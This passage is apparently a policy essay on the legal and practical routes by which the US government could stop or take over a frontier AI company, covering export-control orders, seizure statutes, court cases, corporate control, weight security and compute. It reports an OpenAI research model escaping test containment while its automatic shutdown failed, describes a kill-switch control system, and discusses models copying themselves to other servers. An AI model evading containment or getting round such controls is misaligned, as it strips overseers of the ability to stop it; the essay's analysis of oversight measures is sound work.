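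Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes wording that also covers those organizations' foreign employees, so they no longer had to separate staff by citizenship. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On June 30, 18 days after the letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

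In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to important new models, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Commerce could not have ordered most of this under export law. The government instead got some say over the company's staff time and compute by bargaining while its order was driving away the company's customers every day.

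### What a stop order can reach

The directive showed that the government can get a leading model off the market in an evening with only a letter from Commerce, if the company is willing to obey it. In some cases, a request may be enough. In the last week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

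The order left Anthropic's executives in charge and didn't give the government the weights or a say in what the company trained next. Anthropic's own employees switched off the models, worked out what had gone wrong and built the new filter.

The directive would also have done little about rapid capability growth, because an American researcher using an unreleased model in an American office is not exporting anything. Anthropic could have let its American staff keep using both models to build the next one. Commerce's letter also named the two models, so restricting a successor would have required a new letter, and officials would have had to know the successor existed. Cutting off foreign staff would slow research, but Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it could also shut out some of the people best able to fix the problem.

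The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Giving a foreigner a copy of a model's weights is probably an export, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send prompts and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, because Commerce's own rules have long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't. Commerce had also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied it to every foreigner.

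The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copycat on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the model, selling them to foreigners starts to look like exporting the model. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exempt that version. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require a finding that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

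None of this delayed the order, which Anthropic obeyed on the first evening. The first lawsuit that the Harvard essay mentions, by the company Legion Legaltech, came on June 23, and a week later the controls were no longer in force. A president in a hurry may find a legally doubtful power more useful if it takes effect immediately and the sound alternative takes a month.

### Sanctions and communications powers

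The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. The president can then block or regulate transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government has used IEEPA to stop certain cloud services to Russia.

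A president could use IEEPA to cut off a company's foreign customers, perhaps more convincingly than with export law, and to act against a foreign buyer of stolen weights. The law is poorly suited to use against an American company. The government might be able to freeze foreign investors' shares, but freezing a minority stake wouldn't change who runs the company. The law allows the president to confiscate property outright only after an attack on the United States or during armed hostilities, and only from foreigners involved in them. It also forbids controls on "informational materials", and a company could argue that this covers a model's answers. Courts may be wary as well, since earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which had relied on IEEPA.

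Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a takeover power. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations and other transmitting devices, or let a government department use and control them. The president can do the same with wire networks, which would include the cables that carry most internet traffic, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The owners are entitled to just compensation.

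A president could plausibly use section 606 to cut a data center off from the internet. This might help stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, though asking the network operators would probably be quicker. Using it to take over the data center itself is more doubtful. The act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, so a government lawyer could argue that it covers a data center answering prompts over the internet. The argument is much weaker for a training run, which can last months without any outside communication. In 1934 Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges, and the section contains nothing about model weights, researchers or management.

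### The laws for seizing plants

Two little-known laws let the government seize a business and run it. One is a section of the Selective Service law, 50 U.S.C. 3816. The president first decides that national security requires prompt delivery of some article or material, and a government agency then orders it from a company that can make it. If the company refuses to give the order precedence, misses the deadline, delivers the wrong thing or won't supply it at a reasonable price, the president may "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" belonging to the company and operate it, according to the official text on GovInfo.

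*50 U.S.C. § 3816* does not require the president to declare war or an emergency, and it is the only one of these powers that plainly provides for government operation in peacetime. But its opening clause, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers only articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the old Atomic Energy Commission. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of civilian users is not exclusively for the armed forces. A special version for military hackers might be covered if Congress had authorized its purchase and a court accepted that software is an article. The president also has to consult the National Security Resources Board, which has not existed since 1953.

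If an order would cost more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and then wait 60 days before placing it, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*, a summary of the section. Long congressional recesses don't count toward the 60 days. This wait would make the power useless during an intelligence explosion. But the limit depends only on the price of the order, so a government looking for a pretext could order $20 million worth of military software, wait for the company to refuse, and claim the right to seize facilities worth far more. The text doesn't rule this out, though a judge might well recognize the pretext.

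The other law is 10 U.S.C. 4882, which applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". Its official text, also on GovInfo, lets the president seize a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". "Necessary supplies" could cover far more than weapons. Again, the company must first have refused to fill an order, give it priority or charge a reasonable price. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4882* explains that the owners would get a fair rental and that people who disobeyed could go to prison for up to three years. A president might argue that a race with China over superintelligence had made war imminent. But it would be alarming to announce this, to China as well as the public, just to gain access to an AI company's offices.

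Both laws are based on the assumption that controlling a factory means controlling the business. Soldiers who seized Anthropic's or OpenAI's offices would find desks, laptops and perhaps some local servers. Rented compute may not count as the AI company's own facility, so the government might have to place a separate order with the cloud company and wait for it to refuse before seizing the hardware. The laws fit Google better, but the government would have to separate DeepMind's work from a search engine and an email service that much of the country relies on.

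### Matching the powers to a takeover

A president could also claim the power to act without any statute, as Truman did with the steel mills, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. On the first day, a president would more likely combine an export control directive against the newest model, a Title VII demand for internal records, and a Title I order for priority access or compute. Together, these measures would restrict the company severely and give the government a good deal of information about it, but they would fall short of nationalization because the chief executive would still decide what to research next.

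| Part of a takeover | Closest existing power | What must come first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model's public use | Export control directive | A letter from Commerce | Doubtful for remote use; allows training and internal use by American staff |
| Find out what the company is doing | DPA Title VII | A demand for information | Small fines; ends if the DPA lapses |
| Use an existing model | DPA Title I, priority orders | An order that promotes national defense | The company can contest removal of its usage limits |
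| Obtain the weights | DPA Title I, allocation | A presidential allocation order | No court has decided whether weights are a "material" |
| Redirect compute | DPA Title I, allocation | A presidential allocation order | Rarely used since the Korean War |
| Cut network connections | Communications Act, section 606 | A proclaimed war or threat of war, for wire networks | Doesn't clearly reach the data center itself |
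| Keep the staff working | **None** | – | Title I excludes employment contracts; export controls can only shut foreign staff out |
| Replace the management | Plant-seizure laws | A refused military order; under 10 U.S.C. 4882, also war or imminent war | Written for plants and physical supplies; may not reach rented data centers |
| Take ownership | **None** | – | The requisition power expired in 1953; buying shares needs a willing seller |

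## Could the courts stop a takeover, and would Congress have to act?

A company that lost control of its business to the government would almost certainly sue. It would have a strong case if the president had acted without Congress, because the Supreme Court rejected a seizure of that kind in 1952. Clear authorization from Congress would make the case much weaker and might leave the company arguing mostly about compensation. But courts can take weeks to make even a first ruling, and a lot could change in that time if AI capabilities were growing rapidly.

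### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, hours before the steelworkers' union was due to strike over wages. Congress had passed laws that let a president seize plants under certain conditions, but the government considered their procedures too slow. Truman relied instead on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

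The steel companies went to court the next day. One judge refused to order an immediate halt to the seizure. Another, David Pine, granted a preliminary injunction on April 29, but an appeals court suspended it a day later, so the government kept the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the justices ruled 6–3 for the companies.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act allowed it, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to settle labor disputes. Black found no such power in the Constitution either. Truman's command of the armed forces didn't give him control of private mills at home, and his duty to carry out the laws didn't let him make new ones.

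The ruling went against Truman, but four of the nine justices accepted some emergency power to seize property without a statute. The three dissenters thought the crisis justified the seizure. Justice Tom Clark voted with the majority only because Truman had ignored procedures set by Congress, and thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set none. A government lawyer defending an AI takeover would probably start with these four justices' opinions.

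Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought the president's power depended on what Congress had done about the matter.

| What Congress has done | The president's power, in Jackson's view | An AI takeover that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | One under a new takeover law, or under an old plant-seizure law whose conditions the president has met |
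| Said nothing | Uncertain | A seizure of model weights, if a court accepts that Congress has never dealt with them |
| Refused to allow it | At its lowest | A seizure of a whole company that ignores the limits in existing laws |

Jackson thought Congress had refused Truman the power he claimed. A president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably be in the same position, because Congress let the old requisition power expire in 1953 and attached conditions to the plant-seizure laws that remain. The government could reply that letting a power expire is different from forbidding it, and that Congress has never voted on seizing model weights. If a judge agreed that Congress had said nothing, the facts would matter a great deal, because Jackson expected such cases to depend more on the "imperatives of events" than on legal theory. The government would have a stronger case if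 a model were copying itself onto other companies' servers than if its only evidence were benchmark scores.

### Why an old statute may not be enough

A president who had learned from Truman's defeat would cite a statute, even a poorly fitting one. The company would have to argue about what that statute means. Its best argument might be the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch uses a law to decide a matter of vast economic or political importance.

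The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on President Trump's emergency tariffs is the most relevant recent case. The sanctions law he relied on lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the Court ruled that this didn't include taxing them. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point to two parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that would help an AI company. Roberts found no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency or national security laws. He also noted that no earlier president had used the law to impose tariffs, and he treated that as a sign that it didn't allow them.

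Both points would apply if a president tried to take over an AI company using the DPA's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". No president has used that power to run a software company. An order for priority access to a model would be much safer legally, because such orders are routine.

But only three justices endorsed Roberts's reasoning about the doctrine, so it isn't settled that the doctrine applies in a security emergency. Tariffs are also taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so a court might give a president more room to deal with a dangerous model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, still expected the doctrine to force Congress to pass new legislation before agencies could require approval for AI models. If an agency needs a new law to license a model, it is hard to see how a president could take over the company without one.

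### Free speech and forced changes to a model

The First Amendment would matter most if the government ordered a company to retrain its model, for example to remove its refusals. The company could argue that choosing a model's values is expression. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Forcing Anthropic's staff to train different principles into Claude would resemble forcing a publisher to change its editorial line. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she rejected.

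The government could reply that it wants a working tool, and that an officer who asks a model to plan a supply route isn't asking for Anthropic's opinions and wouldn't mistake the answer for one. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case about an encryption program. The district court treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to the version of a program that only a machine reads. Weights look more like that version, although the case isn't binding and no higher court has settled the question.

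Even if training is speech, the government may restrict speech for a strong enough reason. It could more easily defend an order to stop a model from helping people make pathogens than an order to remove safeguards against such help. A full takeover could avoid much of the problem, because if the government had the weights and its own engineers retrained the model, it wouldn't be forcing the company to express anything.

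A claim of retaliation might therefore be more useful to the company. The government is not allowed to punish a company for criticizing it, even by means that would otherwise be legal. A retaliation claim depends on officials' motives, so their public statements could matter as much as the technical evidence.

### How a company would ask a judge to step in

The company would normally sue the officials carrying out the takeover rather than the president. The steel companies sued Sawyer, so the courts could stop him without issuing an order to Truman.

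The company could first ask for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are for up to about two weeks. A judge can issue one within hours, sometimes before the government has replied. The company could then seek a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. Both sides submit evidence, and the company has to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that a court couldn't repair later. The judge also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest.

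The government would argue that money could repair the harm. In the steel case, the Supreme Court thought the companies' losses might be too hard to measure, and an AI company could make a stronger case. If officials copied its weights to machines it didn't control, it could never be sure afterward that no one else still had them.

Judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on security, since they know less about the threat and a mistake could get people killed. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training that a lower court had imposed to protect whales, largely because it trusted the Navy's judgment about readiness. An AI case would be unusual because the company might understand the danger better than the government. But the company would have a strong reason to play that danger down, and a judge might have only a few days to decide whom to believe.

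Some laws also limit what courts may review. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging unreasonable agency decisions. A company could still argue that officials had acted entirely outside their legal authority or had violated the Constitution. Endrias and Rozenshtein proposed both arguments against a similar limit in one of the procurement laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

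### The Anthropic cases as a test of speed

Those lawsuits are the best recent evidence of how fast courts would act. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Although the government didn't take over Anthropic, Endrias and Rozenshtein thought its actions came close to the start of a "partial nationalization", because the Pentagon seemed ready to destroy a company whose technology it couldn't get on its own terms. Amazon and Google are military contractors, so Hegseth's ban, read strictly, could have cut Anthropic off from the compute it rents from them.

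Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The table counts days from the government's action.

| | Steel mills, 1952 | Anthropic in California | Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts | April 8 | February 27 | March 3 |
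| Company goes to court | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 6 |
| First ruling on emergency relief | Day 1, refused | Day 27, granted | Day 36, refused |
| Main ruling | Day 55, companies win in the Supreme Court | Day 181, Anthropic wins | Day 206, Anthropic loses |

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She delayed its effect for a week so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency suspension, and it complied with the injunction for months. The lawsuit had already helped Anthropic before any judge ruled. The government's lawyers had conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply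 Chain Risk "Designation"* reports. This left a far narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced.

Lin sided mostly with Anthropic in her final ruling on August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The Pentagon had written its entire justification, a four-page memorandum, after Hegseth announced the result. Two days after signing the memorandum, the official responsible emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

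Anthropic lost on one argument that would be central to a takeover case. Citing *Youngstown*, it argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and noted that exceeding a statute isn't automatically a constitutional violation. The president has more say over what agencies buy than over who runs a private company, so the ruling doesn't weaken *Youngstown* much. But it suggests that a company should challenge the officials and the statute they cite rather than rely on a general claim that the president went too far.

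The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to defer. On April 8 it refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court sped up the case but didn't decide it until September 25, when it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would do what the military needed, and that Anthropic had lost the business because it refused a contract term, not because of its views.

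The different outcomes partly reflect different laws. The law at issue in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", a word that poorly describes an American company in a contract dispute. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" and, in urgent cases, lets the Pentagon act before hearing the company's objections. The judges also disagreed about the facts. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked requests from government users. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

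Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, but both results could still change. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Nearly nine months after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic still did not know whether the Pentagon could keep excluding it.

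### What a victory after eight weeks would be worth

Courts would probably treat a seizure as more urgent than a procurement dispute, and the Supreme Court settled the steel seizure case in eight weeks. The steel companies got back mills that could make the same steel as before, but by the time an AI company got back its offices and cloud accounts, the government might already have copied its weights and trained the model further.

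If the company's research had been moving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, eight weeks would produce about 16 weeks of progress at the old rate. In Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade's progress in a year, they would produce about a year and a half of progress. By then, the model the company had lost would be badly out of date, and the government would have its successor.

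A court could order officials to delete their copies and anything they had trained from them. There is some precedent in consumer law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Enforcing such an order against the military would be much harder, because the copies might be on classified networks that the company's experts couldn't inspect. Even if the copies were deleted, government researchers would still know what they had learned from the company's records.

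A late court victory would still return control of the company to its owners and staff, and it could deter the next president. It would also let employees and cloud companies refuse further demands without fear of breaking the law. But it would do little about the original security problem. If the takeover had sped up a dangerous project, a judge couldn't undo that. If officials only wanted a two-month pause, they would have got it even though they lost. Something similar happened with the Fable 5 directive, which Commerce withdrew after 18 days.

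A limited order on the first day might therefore help the company more than a complete victory in the eighth week. The company could ask a judge to let officials into the building but forbid them to copy the weights off its systems, start new training runs or destroy records until a hearing. A judge worried about security would find this order easier to grant because the government could still stop a dangerous model. A government that wanted the model for its own use would find the order less acceptable.

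### What a takeover law would need

Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by passing a takeover law, either in advance or within days of a crisis, as it has with some failing companies. The law would have to define precisely what triggers a takeover. The trigger in the old plant-seizure laws, a refused military order, has little to do with a model that is improving itself. A better trigger might be a written finding, backed by evidence from technical experts outside the president's office, that a particular model threatens mass casualties or is escaping human control, and that a stop order wouldn't be enough.

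Congress would also have to specify in the law what the government may take. To avoid the gaps in the plant-seizure laws, it should list the model's weights, the code, the research records and the cloud contracts, and specify whether officials may train the model or only secure it. Congress should be careful about naming one company, because the Constitution forbids laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. But naming one company wouldn't necessarily make the law invalid. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took custody of former President Nixon's papers and tapes, because its purpose was to preserve them, not to punish him.

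Someone would then have to run the company, and the 2008 law behind the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would be a better model for that than a law that puts the army in charge of a plant. Congress would also have to provide money, because the president can't spend funds that Congress hasn't appropriated, and a frontier AI company would still have to pay its cloud bills. Congress could let whoever runs the company use its revenue, but shutting down a popular model might eliminate most of that revenue.

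Court review is harder to design, because a long hearing could make the law useless and having no hearing would invite abuse. The 2008 law gives a company 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator, but otherwise bars judges from interfering with the conservator's work. Surveillance law may be a better model for an AI crisis. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must then apply to a special court within seven days. A takeover law could likewise let officials secure the weights at once, but require them to get a judge's approval within a week and before doing anything more.

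A law authorizing nationalization would also need an end date. A 1943 law that let President Roosevelt seize plants during labor disputes required the government to return each one within 60 days after normal production resumed. Researchers may never agree that a model has become safe, so a fixed period that only Congress could extend would probably work better for an AI company.

None of the main bills comes close to this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. The department would also prepare options for Congress on superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft uses the same phrase. But preparing options for Congress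 doesn't give the president the power to nationalize a company. It could help a company challenge a takeover in court, since it suggests that Congress expects to make that decision itself.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would let the government block a model only after convincing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would protect companies from orders like the Fable 5 directive, but during rapid capability growth the government might not have proof of such a risk until very late. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to block.

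## How would control of the company, its model weights and its computers change hands?

Even a takeover order that a court would uphold has to be carried out by people with passwords to the company's servers, and on the first day all of them work for the company or its cloud providers. The government would first need authority over the company, so that these people had a reason to follow its instructions. Within hours it would have to decide whether research should continue. Securing the weights would probably take days, and keeping enough compute to use them could take much of the first month.

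### Taking control of the company

A government could buy the company's shares, replace its board, appoint a manager, or leave the company in place and take its assets. Which option would work depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic described its unusual voting arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling stock to the public.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including who fills the remaining board seats. Public investors get one vote per share, but their combined vote can never exceed 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that normally has no votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure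 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

So the government could buy every share on the market and still lose nearly every vote. But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, and a government that owned most of the ordinary shares would decide the outcome. The founders' share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them belong to the company that holds it. Even if all seven left that company on the day of the takeover, the share would still be in force after the first month.

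Replacing the board looks more promising, because it could take the agreement of only four trustees and wouldn't require the government to buy or seize anything. The trust has five seats, one of them empty. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. If they decided that a crisis called for state control, they could elect directors acceptable to the government, and those directors could then appoint a new chief executive.

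But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The new directors also couldn't simply do whatever Washington wanted. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes it as a way to give experts in AI and ethics the power to elect most of the board. Trustees who passed that power to a government could expect a lawsuit.

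In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, imagines a slower way for the government to gain board seats. It would threaten a company until investors lost confidence, then guarantee the company's compute bills in return for the seats. This now seems unlikely to work quickly on Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from its November share sales, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic might need a rescue one day, but probably not at the time a president wanted to take it over.

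A state-appointed manager would avoid most of these problems. A law like the one behind the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac conservatorships would give the manager the shareholders' powers as well as the board's, so the government would not have to deal with Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees separately. The company would also remain the same legal entity, with the same contracts, bank accounts and employees. If the government took assets instead, it would get only the files and machines named in its order, without the organization that made them useful.

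| Route | What it requires | What the government gets | How it could fail at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | Willing sellers and money | A share of future profits and at most 49.9% of the vote | The founders outvote the government |
| Replace the board | The trustees' cooperation | A friendly majority of directors | Founders and employees overrule the trust, or directors refuse orders |
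| Appoint a manager | A new law | The powers of the board and shareholders | Congress doesn't act in time |
| Take assets | Legal authority over each kind of asset | Files and any machines the company owns | Rented compute, contracts and staff stay outside government control |

Google DeepMind has no publicly traded shares for a government to buy. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. The government could put a manager in charge of DeepMind alone, but DeepMind shares data centers, code and computer accounts with the rest of Google. The government would need Google's engineers to separate these systems, or it would have to supervise much of Google.

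Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A US order could bind Alphabet, which could then instruct DeepMind, but British ministers might object. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them review changes of control at AI companies.

### Stopping or continuing the research

The new manager's most urgent decision would be whether to let the company's research runs continue. During rapid capability growth, thousands of AI agents could be writing code and running experiments, some with access to sensitive systems. Leaving them running would be reckless if the change of employer distracted the staff who normally monitor them.

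On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during a test that should have kept it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

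OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the trouble and planned a new one with better alignment training.

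This took eleven days even though the company's own engineers were looking for a problem they had already identified. A government manager might have to check the whole research system with staff who didn't trust the new management. The pause was also OpenAI's second in less than three months, and the security measures it had announced after the first hadn't prevented the September incident.

The company has since built a much faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring software or a person first marks a job as stopped. When that job next asks a model for output, the system checks its permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because temporarily stored permissions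 have to expire. If somebody disables or tampers with the control system, it refuses all requests until it is working again.

Whoever controlled such a system could stop much of a company's research almost at once, so officials would want access to it in the first hour. An employee who sabotaged the system to keep the research going would stop the research instead. The system stops models from producing output, but this may not stop pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from stored text. OpenAI's customer services run on a separate setup with its own shutdown process. No switch inside the company can stop a copy of the weights that somebody is already running elsewhere.

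A general halt could also turn off monitoring systems the government needs. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor other models, and a company might use AI models to watch its network for intruders. The manager would have to exempt these systems before stopping everything else.

The argument for stopping at first is that a pause is usually easy to reverse. Companies save their training runs at regular intervals, so a run can restart from its last saved version. If research had been moving at twice its old pace, an eleven-day pause would lose about three weeks of progress at the old rate. That loss could matter to a government that had taken over because it feared China was ahead, but a government that feared losing control of the models would worry more about what they might do in those eleven days if they kept running.

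Either way, a sensible default would be to stop the internal agents until the manager knew who was monitoring them, and to leave older models running for customers. The manager could decide separately about pretraining, which is expensive to interrupt but gives a model fewer chances to act.

### Securing the weights

A frontier AI company has many copies of its weights. It saves new versions during training, keeps older ones for research, and loads copies onto the machines that serve customers. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies also run in other companies' data centers. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic had also integrated Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon. Some computers serving the government may therefore already hold Claude's weights, though officials can't necessarily read or copy them.

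Companies normally encrypt stored weights, so the people who control the encryption keys and administrator accounts matter more than the guards at the data center. The government might lock itself out if it dismissed these administrators immediately, but if they kept full access, an angry employee could copy the weights or destroy the keys, making every encrypted copy useless. Amazon's key-management service waits at least seven days before permanently deleting a key, which would leave time to cancel the deletion. A company that keeps keys on its own hardware may not have that protection.

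Changing everyone's permissions before changing the staff would probably be safest. Officials could ask the cloud companies to block deletions and preserve backups. They could also require a government engineer and a company engineer to jointly approve any access to the weights or keys, and keep the access records where neither engineer could alter them alone. AI agents would need new permissions too, since an agent with an administrator's credentials can do much of what the administrator can.

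The engineers would then have to check that they had the right files. They could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit in a file changes, and compare it with one recorded before the takeover. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the first hash was recorded. It wouldn't rule out a hidden flaw from training, or a copy an employee had made the week before the takeover. Access records might show the copy, unless the employee had erased them.

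Protections against theft of the weights could also slow their transfer to the government. In 2025 Anthropic described limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a large model file. At five megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than two days. Officials copying the weights to a government site would face the same limit unless they got an exception, which would weaken the protection against theft while the company was in turmoil.

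The best-known standard for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote for the think tank RAND. They defined five levels by the attacker that a company should be able to stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professionals looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** organized criminals and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable states.
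- **Level 5:** those states' highest-priority operations.

Nevo and colleagues' early recommendations include keeping weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access to them, watching for disloyal insiders, and hiring outsiders to attack the defenses. The highest security level needs isolated networks and specialized hardware, and they expected it to take years and require help from national security agencies.

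A takeover can't bring a company to the highest level of security in a month. It could easily make security worse for a while by adding new accounts, unfamiliar staff and extra copies of the weights. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, and an unwelcome takeover could turn some employees into that kind of threat. For the first month, the government would probably do better to reduce the number of copies than to move them to a new facility.

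The government might also get less from the files than it hoped. Jhallard points out that another company would know how to use extra chips immediately but might struggle with research methods designed around a different model. Officials with the weights could run the current model but would still need people who knew how to improve it.

### Keeping the compute

Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts more than leases. A government that took over Anthropic would have to keep paying these bills to use the computers.

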